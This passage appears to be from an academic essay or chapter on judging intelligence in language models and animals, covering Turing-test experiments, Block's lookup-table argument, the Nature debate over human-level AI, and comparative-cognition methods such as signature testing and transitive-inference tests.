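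| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 beat the real people significantly more than half the time in both groups. LLaMa did so only among the Prolific participants. Five minutes may be too short for a careful judgement, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. The extra time did not enable people to pick out the two LLMs. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa won 56 per cent and ELIZA won 17 per cent.

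These results easily satisfy Turing's forecast. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa won more than 30 per cent of games overall even without the persona prompt. But ELIZA, which uses a few rules written in the 1960s, won 27 per cent with the Prolific participants, so winning 30 per cent is weak evidence of intelligence.

### The persona prompt and the interrogators' reasons

Jones and Bergen told even the models without the persona prompt that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also gave these models the game's instructions and some recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier study.

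GPT-4.5 had the same weights in both conditions, so the character doubled its win rate without any change in what the model had learned. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. This is a good defence of the claim that the models passed, but the people who wrote the prompt had already worked out what sort of person would be convincing, which is a large part of the task. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that takes.

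GPT-4o never received the persona prompt in these experiments, so its 21 per cent is a poor measure of how well it could imitate a person. In an earlier study, where interrogators talked to only one witness at a time, they judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77 per cent of the time.

The interrogators' questions also limit what the results can establish. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, as expected from the gaming problem, because the training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for making a model ignore its instructions, though few did this.

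Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing the style of the writing, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness did not know something. A model that answered every question brilliantly would therefore be identifiable as a machine, so failing this test is very weak evidence that a machine lacks intelligence.

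ELIZA scored about as well as the far more capable GPT-4o. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness fits the interrogator's expectations of people and defies their expectations of AI. This explains how a machine can seem more human than a human. It also means that GPT-4.5 was not strictly indistinguishable from people, because someone who reversed every verdict would have identified it 73 per cent of the time.

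A model can win through slang and typos if the interrogator judges by them. Jones and Bergen therefore seem to overstate their case when they argue that superficial tricks cannot account for the success, on the grounds that a model has to seem more human than the real person in the other chat. But the tricks also need a coherent conversation, which ELIZA could rarely provide. The experiments are good evidence that the models could converse sensibly for 15 minutes on subjects that somebody else chose, which is a modest form of generality. Stronger evidence would require interrogators who know how to look for weaknesses, and Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts, paying for correct answers and letting people practise.

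### Block's argument

Even a much harder version of the test would face an objection that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. He imagined a machine whose programmers have written a sensible reply to every message that could begin a conversation, then to every message that could come next, and so on until the time runs out. The machine looks up the conversation so far in this enormous tree and prints the stored reply. It has a separate entry for each situation, just as Descartes thought a talking machine would need a separate part for each one.

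The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Such a machine is conceivable. A conversation of limited length can go in only a finite number of ways, so the tree could in principle be complete.
2. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person.
3. The machine is not intelligent, because the programmers did all the thinking and it only looks up the results.
4. So sensible conversation does not guarantee intelligence.
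5. A person and the machine could give exactly the same replies, although only the person is intelligent.
6. So intelligence depends at least partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

One reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose, very conservatively, that an interrogator can choose among 1,000 messages at each turn. The machine then needs a trillion stored replies for the fourth turn alone. For the 27th it needs 10^81, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

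In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin answers that the size of the table is irrelevant, because Block needs only a conceivable case to show that good output and intelligence are different things. Maudlin adds that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good output can be much smaller than the universe. However, this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question people hoped to answer by examining their behaviour.

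One could also reject the third premise. Block thought his machine had the intelligence of a toaster, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the machine does process information, if very inefficiently, and that someone might therefore credit it with a little intelligence. Few people will find this view attractive, since the machine would do exactly the same thing if the stored replies were nonsense.

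Coelho Mollo does not need to settle either dispute, because his working description only has to be useful for actual systems and realistic future ones. It may fail in such outlandish cases, and he doubts that intuitions about them deserve much weight.

If conversation is treated only as evidence of intelligence, the fourth step of Block's argument is true but barely weakens that evidence. The likelihood ratio depends on how often the systems that might really be replying would converse this well without intelligence, and Block's machine does not make that more frequent because nobody can build it.

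Smaller tables are feasible. With 1,000 possible messages per turn, a complete tree for two turns needs only about a million replies, and a program that combines stored phrases with a few rules needs far fewer. The shorter and more predictable a conversation is, the more easily a program can get through it with stored replies, as Block's machine would. Showing that one table is impossible to build also does not rule out other ways of talking well without intelligence, as the encyclopedia notes.

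The sixth step also holds in a weaker form, as a claim about evidence. If engineers found an interrogator's exact question stored in a chatbot alongside the answer it gave, they would stop treating that answer as a sign of intelligence, even though the answer would be the same. Whether intelligence consists partly in the right kind of process remains open, but knowing how a reply was produced clearly affects how much it counts as evidence of intelligence.

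### The case for general intelligence in current models

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the broader argument that it does. The four researchers, all at the University of California San Diego, are the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

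Chen and colleagues' argument depends on judging people and machines by the same standard. We infer that other people understand from what they say and how they solve problems, without examining their brains, and we become more confident as the evidence accumulates. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. If someone can do algebra, write a letter of condolence and plan a journey, a general ability explains this better than a separate trick for each task. Chen and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to LLMs.

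Chen and colleagues grade the evidence in three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They judged that leading models had reached the expert tier. They do not require the superhuman tier, because hardly any people would reach it.

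The tiers make the argument much stronger than conversation alone would, because slang and typos can make a system seem human but do not help it solve olympiad problems. But successes in many fields are not independent evidence if the same training text contributed to all of them.

Chen and colleagues also answer several objections. The table pairs some of their answers with responses from philosophers on Daily Nous.

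| Objection to intelligence in LLMs | Answer from Chen and colleagues | Critics' response |
|---|---|---|
| They confidently state falsehoods | People have false memories and biases too | The models' mistakes are of a different kind |
| They need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one | The gap is too large to be just a difference in speed |
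| They do not act on their own initiative | An oracle that only answered questions could be intelligent | General intelligence may require forming new goals |
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking dealt with the world mostly through text and synthesised speech | Hawking had a body and acted on his own goals |
| They have no model of the world | A world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if things were different | John Searle argued that a system could give right answers by following rules it does not understand |

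The answer about learning is the least convincing. Two chess masters who play equally well have equal skill, but by Fridland's or Chollet's account, the one who learned faster is more intelligent. A better answer would be that recent models learn the rules of new games quickly, though they already know a great deal from training.

The oracle fits poorly with Coelho Mollo's list of four symptoms of intelligence because it only answers questions and so shows little goal-directedness. This is less of a problem for LLM agents, which can pursue a goal through many steps after a single request. The answer about bodies is stronger, because a system can show all four symptoms without arms or legs.

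Critics also say that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine patterns from their training text. If that were all they did, they should fail at truly new problems. Their success at unfamiliar games counts against the claim, unless "recombining" is defined so broadly that it would also describe most human problem solving.

Maudlin attacks the demand for equal treatment itself. A quick look in a grocery shop is normally enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. But someone who knows that many people have been making imitation fruit should look more closely, and Maudlin sees no bias in that. Similarly, whether an answer came from a human brain or an engineered system is relevant, because an inference to the best explanation should use everything we know.

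He is right that the same answer can be stronger evidence from a person than from a machine. But someone who suspects that a model has memorised its answers can ask it new questions, just as they could cut open a piece of fruit they suspect is wax. As a model passes tests that it would fail if it relied on the suspected shortcut, its origin matters less. Maudlin goes further and says that no output alone could convince him, which makes sense if he wants a guarantee but not if he is weighing evidence.

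### Replies to the *Nature* article

*Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* appeared in *Nature* as a reply, and Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a longer version of it in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining artificial general intelligence, which originally meant flexible and robust competence in a wide range of environments, including new ones. They see no evidence that models have met that standard. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train models on the tests or on similar material. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models gave right answers even when key information was missing, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions.

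LLMs also raise the many-to-one problem, in which different processes can produce the same behaviour. In one study, LLMs often agreed with people about how reliable a news source was. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

But this difference is itself a difference in behaviour, and a test that scored confidence as well as verdicts would reveal it.

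The reply's account of AI in mathematics is already out of date. It plays down AI's results as isolated solutions to sometimes obscure problems, found by recombining known techniques, but AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in the field. Epoch's tests of everyday work suggest that the reply's complaint about reliability has held up better.

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a second reply in *Nature*, argues that people and LLMs are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, whereas engineers built LLMs and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci thinks this principle already explains what LLMs do, so the explanation does not need to include intelligence. To establish general intelligence, someone would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism cannot explain.

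Humans could fail this standard too. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the activity of nerve cells, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Token prediction is also a very incomplete explanation of a model's behaviour, since we cannot infer from it whether the model will solve a particular equation. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the original article, says in Johnson's account that researchers do not understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems.

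In *Turing cycles* (2026), the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects mainly to the question of whether current models have human-level intelligence. Magnus argues that such intelligence is a tangle of abilities, so the models have it in one sense and lack it in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly describes AI as combining superhuman and subhuman abilities in an unfamiliar pattern. This view seems to describe the evidence more accurately than a plain yes or no. Chen and colleagues could accept much of it, because they do not require a generally intelligent system to be good at everything, but they would still have to say how many gaps such a system can have.

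A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, asks what exactly people are calling intelligent. It could be a family of models, one model, or a single conversation. The answer matters in practice because, in the San Diego experiments, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with one prompt and 36 per cent with another. Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by making claims about a particular model with particular instructions and tools.

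### What evidence from inside a model could add

Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do, whatever they are made of. But functionalists do not have to rely on conversation alone. Most also care about how a system's inner states affect one another, so they can agree with Block that a giant look-up table lacks the right internal organisation. Finding out whether an LLM has that organisation requires examining its internal workings.

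Another commenter on Leiter Reports, who has reviewed this research with the philosopher Raphaël Millière, says it is hard to test the common sceptical claim that LLMs only interpolate, meaning that they fill gaps between their training examples and cannot go beyond them. Text can vary in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the examples in some respect. The commenter suggests that it may be more useful to ask what procedure a model follows, which such research can help to answer.

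Researchers have found small circuits in language models called induction heads. These find an earlier place where the current word appeared and make the model more likely to repeat what followed it there. If a story introduces a "Captain Zorbel", the circuit helps the model write "Zorbel" the next time it reaches "Captain". The procedure is very simple, but it works for names that never occurred in training, so a stored list of names cannot explain it.

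When researchers find a pattern inside a network, they check that the network uses it by changing the pattern and observing the effect. Suppose they think a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. They run it on 2 + 3 + 4 and on 6 + 1 + 8, and find the activity that seems to represent the sum of the first two numbers. Then they copy this activity from the second run into the first. If they are right, the network should now add 7 and 4 and answer 11, which is not the answer to either original sum. A program that looked up finished answers would have no partial sum to copy.

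An experiment like this can show that a model calculates an answer, which gives researchers reason to expect it to succeed with numbers they have not tried. But the experiment covers only one task, and a model may add properly but answer questions about history from memory. The commenter mentions evidence both for and against models forming systematic models of the world, so researchers will probably have to examine one ability at a time.

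Internal evidence cannot replace behaviour either, because researchers call a circuit an adder for what it contributes to the model's answers, and they have no list of intelligent mechanisms to check it against. But internal evidence can help explain a difference that behavioural tests have found. When a model gives a confident verdict on a news source despite having little evidence, for example, researchers could look for activity that tracks how uncertain the evidence is, and strengthen it to see whether the verdict becomes more cautious. If it does, the model represented the uncertainty but made too little use of it. If they find no such activity, the model may never have represented the uncertainty.

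## What failures and patterns of error show

When a language model gives a confident verdict on thin evidence, researchers can learn more from the kind of mistake it made than from the fact that it was wrong. Many studies nevertheless report only whether a system passed, and readers tend to assume that a system that fails lacks the ability. That assumption is poor if systems with the ability would also fail fairly often.

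In the invented test with open cups, 4 of the 20 ravens with the memory and 48 of the 80 without it fail. A failure therefore lowers the probability that a bird has the memory from 0.2 to about 0.08.

Suppose the raven watches from one side of the table but has to choose from the other. It must then work out how the row of cups looks from behind, which is unrelated to remembering a place for an hour. Say this cuts the success rate of the birds with the memory to 45 per cent, while those that guess or follow the smell do as well as before. Then 11 of the 20 birds with the memory fail, along with the same 48 others, and a failure lowers the probability that a bird has the memory only to about 0.19.

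| Invented test | Success rate with the ability | Success rate without it | Probability after success | Probability after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird chooses from the side it watched from | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Bird chooses from the opposite side | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The researcher learns almost nothing from the harder version, whatever the bird does. If she doesn't notice its extra demand, she will interpret a failure as if it came from the easier version and be far too confident that the bird has no memory.

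Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student who cheats performs well without the competence, and a student who panics performs badly despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) points out that psychologists allow for both possibilities in people, whereas researchers who study LLMs almost always use the distinction to question successes. Contamination and shortcuts give them good reason to do so, but they should not take failures at face value either.

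### Dogs, numbers and pictures

Object permanence is the ability to keep track of objects that are out of sight. In a common test, the experimenter shows a dog a treat in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat, so early researchers concluded that dogs could not follow a hidden object.

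Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz explain in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, the published version of their comment, that the container distracted the dogs, which kept track of it instead of the treat. In 2014 Corsin Müller and colleagues found that using such a container made dogs do worse even when they could see the treat being moved. Several other kinds of test now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

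LLMs had a comparable problem with long numbers. A few years ago they often got large sums wrong, which made it tempting to conclude that they could not reason about quantities. Part of the trouble was how their software divided numbers into tokens, since a model handles each token as a single symbol. Suppose the software cuts numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. The sum 8500 + 6500 = 15000 then becomes

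850|0 + 650|0 = 150|00

and the groups in the answer don't line up with those in the question. Starting from the right, it becomes

8|500 + 6|500 = 15|000

When numbers are divided into three-digit groups from the right, the model can add them group by group. If the right-hand groups sum to 1000 and the left-hand groups are 8 and 6, it can write 000, carry 1, and then add 8, 6 and 1. Voudouris and colleagues report that dividing numbers this way greatly improved LLMs' performance, so the models could do more arithmetic than the original tests had shown. The weakness is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-6 Astra, which solves nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, can clearly reason about numbers.

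A required answer format can also hide an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. It may fail a false-belief test because it doesn't reply in the required format, even though it assigns a higher probability to the correct ending of the story than to the wrong one.

Beger and colleagues found that performance on the ConceptARC puzzles depended heavily on format. Without programming tools, o3 solved 77.1 per cent of the puzzles as text but 5.6 per cent as pictures. Tools raised its score on pictures about fivefold, probably because they let it run image-processing software. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the intended rule for more picture puzzles than they solved, about four times as many in Gemini's case.

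Poor vision can make a model miss the rule as well as spoil the final drawing. With tools, o3 stated the intended rule for at least 55 per cent of the text puzzles, counting only those it solved, but for 40 per cent of the picture puzzles. It probably missed some rules because it misread the examples, so these scores are poor evidence of how well it could reason about shapes it saw clearly. They are good evidence that it would have been unreliable at a job involving pictures.

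### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail applied this sort of doubt to nearly the whole of comparative psychology. He concluded that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates" in intelligence, apart from humans, in a passage that *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* quotes. His argument goes roughly like this:

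1. Species differ in what they can perceive, how they can move and what they want. Macphail called such things contextual variables.
2. Any of these differences can make one species do worse than another on a task, even if the two are equally intelligent.
3. Researchers had not ruled out such causes for the differences they reported.
4. So nobody had good reason to reject the null hypothesis that all non-human vertebrates are equally intelligent.

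Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, points out that in Harlow's learning-set tasks, rats did much worse than monkeys when they had to recognise objects by sight, but rivalled them when the tasks used smells.

Zentall's pigeons had to peck whichever of three lights differed in colour from the other two, and they hardly learned to do so. With five lights they learned quickly, and with 25 they learned very quickly, although a random peck would then be right only 4 per cent of the time. The odd light apparently stood out more when there were more matching ones. An experimenter who had tried only three lights might have concluded that pigeons could not learn the task.

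Macphail's critics objected that his hypothesis is very hard to refute. Whenever a species fails, a defender can suggest another contextual variable to explain the failure, and nobody can test them all. Zentall, who is sympathetic to Macphail, asks how an experimenter could know she had found the best conditions for an animal.

Macphail's premises also don't sufficiently support the conclusion that all these species are equally intelligent. If researchers have not ruled out contextual causes, they don't know whether two species differ in intelligence, and this uncertainty is not a reason to believe that the species are the same.

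Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, derive a prediction whose failure could count against Macphail's hypothesis. If only context explains differences in performance between species, those differences should generally be larger between distantly related species, because it is harder to design one task that suits both. However, great apes, parrots and crows all find food after someone has moved it inside a container, whereas several mammals and birds more closely related to one of these groups fail.

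This pattern is fairly good evidence of real differences, but the dogs are a reason for caution. Bastos and Taylor argue that context cannot explain the failures of mammals that succeed when they can see the food move. Their argument holds only if the easier version uses the same container. If the experimenter moves the food by hand in the easier version and inside a container in the harder one, the container may still explain the failures.

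Clark's nutcrackers outperformed the jays at remembering positions but not colours, which is harder for Macphail to explain. A defender of his view would need to name a contextual variable that affects memory for positions but not for colours, and such a variable would start to look like a difference in ability.

### Self-control in 36 species

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published one of the largest comparisons of this kind, with 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (Beran, 2015) describes its two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the side. The tube was then replaced with a transparent one, and the animal made an error if it reached straight for the visible food and hit the wall. In the A-not-B task, the food was always in one place until the final trial, when the experimenter moved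 it while the animal watched. The animal made an error if it searched the old place.

MacLean and colleagues found that absolute brain volume was the best predictor of a species' success on tests of self-control. Species with more varied diets also tended to do better, but the size of a species' social group was not a strong predictor.

The A-not-B task is used to test self-control, but it also requires an animal to follow a human hand. New Caledonian crows did badly at first. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues then trained some crows to watch a hand put food in one of several containers. These birds did about as well as great apes, so the crows' earlier failures probably had little to do with self-control.

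The link with brain size also became less convincing when researchers tested more birds. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, found that these birds matched the apes on the cylinder task. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that larger-brained birds did better than smaller-brained ones, but that birds performed as well as primates with much larger brains. Brain volume may therefore predict performance within a group of related species, but not reliably across groups.

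Beran questioned whether the tasks measured self-control. The term can mean giving up a small reward now for a better one later, or just holding back a movement that doesn't work. An animal at the transparent tube only has to hold back a movement, since it gives up nothing by going round the side. Even tests of holding back a movement may not all measure the same ability, because dogs that did well on one did not consistently do well on others.

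*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* reanalyses the A-not-B results and finds that only monkeys and apes did better than chance, which was one in three with three cups. The sample included very few bird species, so this is weak evidence about birds. The reanalysis also suggests that the other animals may have kept returning to the cup that used to hold the food.

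Which cup an animal chooses is more informative than its overall score. A confused animal would choose each cup about equally often, whereas one that couldn't suppress a habit would keep choosing the old cup. But a crow that had not followed the hand would also choose the old cup, because it had last found food there.

Jelbert's training distinguishes between these explanations. Bastos and Taylor recommend giving every species a simple baseline task like this to check that the animals can handle every part of the main test that doesn't depend on the ability being studied.

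### How signature testing works

In *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence* (2015), Taylor argues that a century of asking whether animals can solve problems has produced plenty of debate but little progress. Taylor and colleagues recommend looking for signatures instead, meaning the characteristic errors, biases and limits of a process. The method has roughly five steps:

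1. List the processes that could produce the behaviour.
2. Work out what mistakes each process would lead to, and where it would stop working.
3. Find a situation in which the processes lead to different mistakes.
4. Run the test and see which mistakes occur.
5. Repeat this with other signatures, because one mistake may fit several processes.

Predicting mistakes before the test matters because almost anyone can explain them afterwards. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* similarly recommends that AI researchers define an ability and specify its signatures before writing any test questions.

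The University of Auckland's *Smarter than we thought* (2020) describes an experiment by Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor with six kea, mountain parrots from New Zealand. The birds learned that a black token always earned food and an orange one never did. They then saw two jars of mixed tokens. Someone took a token from each jar, keeping both hidden, and the bird chose between them.

A bird that prefers the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens will do well, but simpler rules often lead to the same choice, such as choosing the jar with the most black tokens or avoiding the one with the most orange tokens. The invented numbers below show how an experimenter can make these rules lead to different choices.

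| Way of choosing | Jar A (10 black, 5 orange) or jar B (40 black, 60 orange) | Jar C (60 black, 20 orange) or jar D (5 black, 10 orange) |
|---|---|---|
| Most black tokens | B | C |
| Fewest orange tokens | A | D |
| Highest proportion of black tokens | A (67% against 40%) | C (75% against 33%) |

When an animal chooses between jars that hold both rewarding and unrewarding objects, comparing proportions leads it to the better jar, while the other rules each lead to a predictable mistake. Bastos and Taylor report that kea and great apes relied on proportions, while capuchin monkeys appeared to avoid whichever jar held more of the unrewarding objects. Capuchins can therefore succeed in many versions of the task, but an experimenter who knows their rule can predict where they will fail.

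The kea also passed two further tests. In one, both jars held the same mix of tokens, but a barrier inside each jar kept the experimenter's hand from reaching the tokens below it. The birds took account of which tokens were above the barrier, whereas a bird that compared the whole jars would have had no preference.

In the other test, one person kept taking black tokens from a jar that was mostly orange, while another took them from a jar that was mostly black. When both then used evenly mixed jars, the kea preferred the person who had seemed to be picking out black tokens. Simply associating a person with black tokens can't explain this preference, since both people had produced them. Surprise might have drawn the birds' attention to the person who kept finding the rarer colour, but it would not explain how they dealt with the barriers. Because only six birds were tested, the combination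 of several signatures is more convincing than any one result.

### Transitive inference in a language model

Someone who learns that Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cara can work out that Ann is taller than Cara. This is transitive inference, which researchers have studied in animals from rats to paper wasps. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on transitive inference to show how methods from animal research could improve tests of LLMs.

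Researchers gave a model a chain of seven items by stating how each compared with its neighbour, and asked about every pair. In one version, the items were animals in their real order of size. Another version reversed this order, so the prompt contained false statements, such as that a mouse is bigger than a cat. A third used random strings of characters, which have no familiar order.

The three versions help distinguish between several ways a model could produce its answers. A model that only recalled the sizes of real animals would do well with the true order, guess with the strings, and get nearly everything wrong with the reversed order. A model that copied the six pairs in the prompt and guessed the other 15 would get about half of its guesses right, so it would average about 64 per cent in each version ((6 + 7.5) / 21). A model that worked everything out from the prompt would do equally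 well in all three.

| Process | Real order | Random strings | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls real sizes | About 100% | About 50% | About 0% |
| Copies the given pairs and guesses the rest | About 64% | About 64% | About 64% |
| Works out the order from the prompt | High | Equally high | Equally high |
| GPT-4o's result | 97% | 92% | 78% |

None of the three processes explains these results on its own. GPT-4o's score of 92 per cent on random strings is good evidence that it could combine the statements in the prompt. The drop to 78 per cent suggests that its knowledge of real animals sometimes interfered. People also make more mistakes when they reason from statements they know to be false, so these errors alone do not show that the model reasoned differently from people.

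Rane and colleagues then removed words like "bigger" and used a method designed for animals. They showed the model two of seven unrelated words at a time and told it whether its choice was correct. The seven words had a fixed order, and the training pairs were neighbours in that order, with the earlier word always correct. GPT-4o learned these pairs within three to five trials each. After 60 training trials, it got 40 per cent right on pairs of words that had not appeared together before, about the level of guessing.

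*Position* concludes that GPT-4o lacked a general ability to make transitive inferences. The result shows that its success depended on how the problem was presented, but the conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Nobody had told the model that the words formed an order, and a set of pairs doesn't always form one. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but it doesn't follow that rock beats paper. A careful reasoner could therefore have learned every pair and still had no logical basis for choosing between two words it had never compared. A fairer test would add a version in which the prompt states that the words have a fixed ranking. If the model still guessed, that would be much better evidence that it couldn't combine the pairs.

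### When two processes share a signature

The same experiment gives grounds for an objection to signature testing. When people, monkeys and pigeons learn a long chain, they usually compare items more accurately if the items are far apart, such as the second and sixth rather than the second and fourth. Rane and colleagues also found this symbolic distance effect in GPT-4o, in all six versions of the task with explicit comparisons.

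One explanation is that the animal arranges the items along a mental line, where distant points are easier to tell apart. But associative learning can produce the same effect. Rewarded and unrewarded choices during training may leave each item with a learned value, highest at the top of the chain and lowest at the bottom. An animal that picks the item with the higher value will be more accurate when the values are further apart.

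Suppose the values of neighbouring items differ by 0.5. With the choice formula from Lind's simulation and β set to 1, the animal chooses the second item over the fourth 73 per cent of the time, and over the sixth 88 per cent of the time. The animal shows the distance effect without representing any order. The effect therefore rules out pure guessing, but has a likelihood ratio near 1 for these two explanations. The many-to-one problem applies to error patterns as well as to successes.

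Researchers can look for behaviour that the processes don't share. For example, an experimenter could give an animal hundreds of extra trials with only the last two items in the chain. The second-to-last item would earn many rewards, which should raise its value. An animal that relies on values might then wrongly prefer it to items higher up, but an animal that relies on the order should not, because the extra trials don't change the item's position.

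An animal can also use different processes in different set-ups. *Position* describes an experiment in which pigeons had to choose a picture that matched one they had just seen. Pigeons that trained with 24 pictures memorised the individual answers, but with larger sets, of up to 768 pictures, they switched to a general rule. A signature found in one set-up shows how the animal solved that version of the task, so the result with 24 pictures does not show that pigeons can only memorise.

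The objection therefore limits what one signature can establish, but it doesn't undermine the method, because a researcher who has found several signatures can rule out any process that doesn't predict them all.

### Shared tests for animals, people and machines

Patterns of error are easier to compare when different systems do the same tasks. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated arena built for this purpose. The AI agent is a ball that rolls forwards or backwards and turns. It sees the arena through a single camera and earns rewards by reaching coloured spheres that represent food. Experimenters can add walls, ramps, boxes and transparent tubes, and can switch off the lights to test what the agent remembers.

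The environment has 300 tests based on research with animals, such as mazes and detours round barriers. For a competition in 2019, the organisers kept the tests secret so that nobody could train an agent on them. They provided a practice arena because an agent, unlike a rat, starts without knowing how to push a box or avoid a wall.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compares children aged 6 to 10 with agents from the competition. The children did better on most tests, including detours and object permanence, but the two groups did about equally well at basic navigation. Both did badly when they had to use objects as tools. The agents were reinforcement-learning programs from 2019, so the results are weak evidence about current AI. Other animals have done only the physical versions of these tasks, so the environment has not yet provided a direct comparison with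 them.

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a much broader collection of 258 experiments from 100 published papers. It converts them into a common format that produces both a web page for people and a prompt for models. The experiments cover everyday reasoning about objects, causes, language and other people's minds. Many have no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves for an accident, so the main score measures how closely a model's answers follow people's.

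The score is R², the square of the correlation between the average human answers and the model's average answers. A value of 1 means the two sets of averages fall exactly on a straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means no linear relationship. Wu and colleagues also compared randomly chosen halves of the human participants to find out how high a score could reasonably be.

| Type of experiment | Best model's R² | R² between groups of people |
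|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The 50 models date from April 2024 to April 2026, so they don't include the newest ones. Larger models generally matched people better, but progress was much slower than in mathematics and coding, where scores on some older tests have nearly reached their maximum.

R² doesn't capture every difference between a model's answers and people's. If people rate the blame of three drivers at 20, 50 and 80, and a model rates it at 50, 65 and 80, R² is exactly 1, although the model assigns the first driver much more blame. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the full spread of answers. The best models were again further from people than groups of people were from one another.

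Unreliable human data do not seem to explain the gap between the models' answers and people's. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their answers matched the original human answers with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models also do not seem to have relied much on memory of the published studies. Gemini could name only 29 of 175 papers from their materials, and the models that recognised studies best did not match people significantly better on the ones they recognised.

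A low R² does not mean that a model is unintelligent. Coelho Mollo's symptoms don't require a model or a raven to judge blame as people do. In the eleven experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79 per cent and Gemini 73 per cent. The difference was not significant, though eleven experiments are too few to show that the two are equal. People got about a fifth of the answers wrong, so comparing Gemini with a person who never errs would be what Buckner calls anthropofabulation.

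CogGym is more useful for comparing processes because many of the original experiments changed one factor at a time, so researchers could check whether a model responds to the same factors as people. Wu and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model might infer what someone wants but ignore how much effort it would take to get it. That would be a signature in Taylor's sense, and a single average across 258 experiments would hide it.

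### Whether an identical task is a fair comparison

Giving people and models the same task removes some unfair differences in testing. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people in experiments often get instructions and practice trials while models get neither. CogGym reduces this problem by generating the human and model versions of a task from one specification. But the same materials can still demand more of one system than another. A person watches a short video with little effort, whereas a model may have to process a very long series of tokens. Wu and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the low scores on video.

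Adapting the task to each species makes their scores harder to compare. Apes learned the trap-tube task much faster when they could pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away. If an experimenter lets apes pull and makes crows push, she won't know whether a difference in their scores comes from the species or from the way they had to move the food. Bastos and Taylor consider adapting the task as problematic as giving every species the same one.

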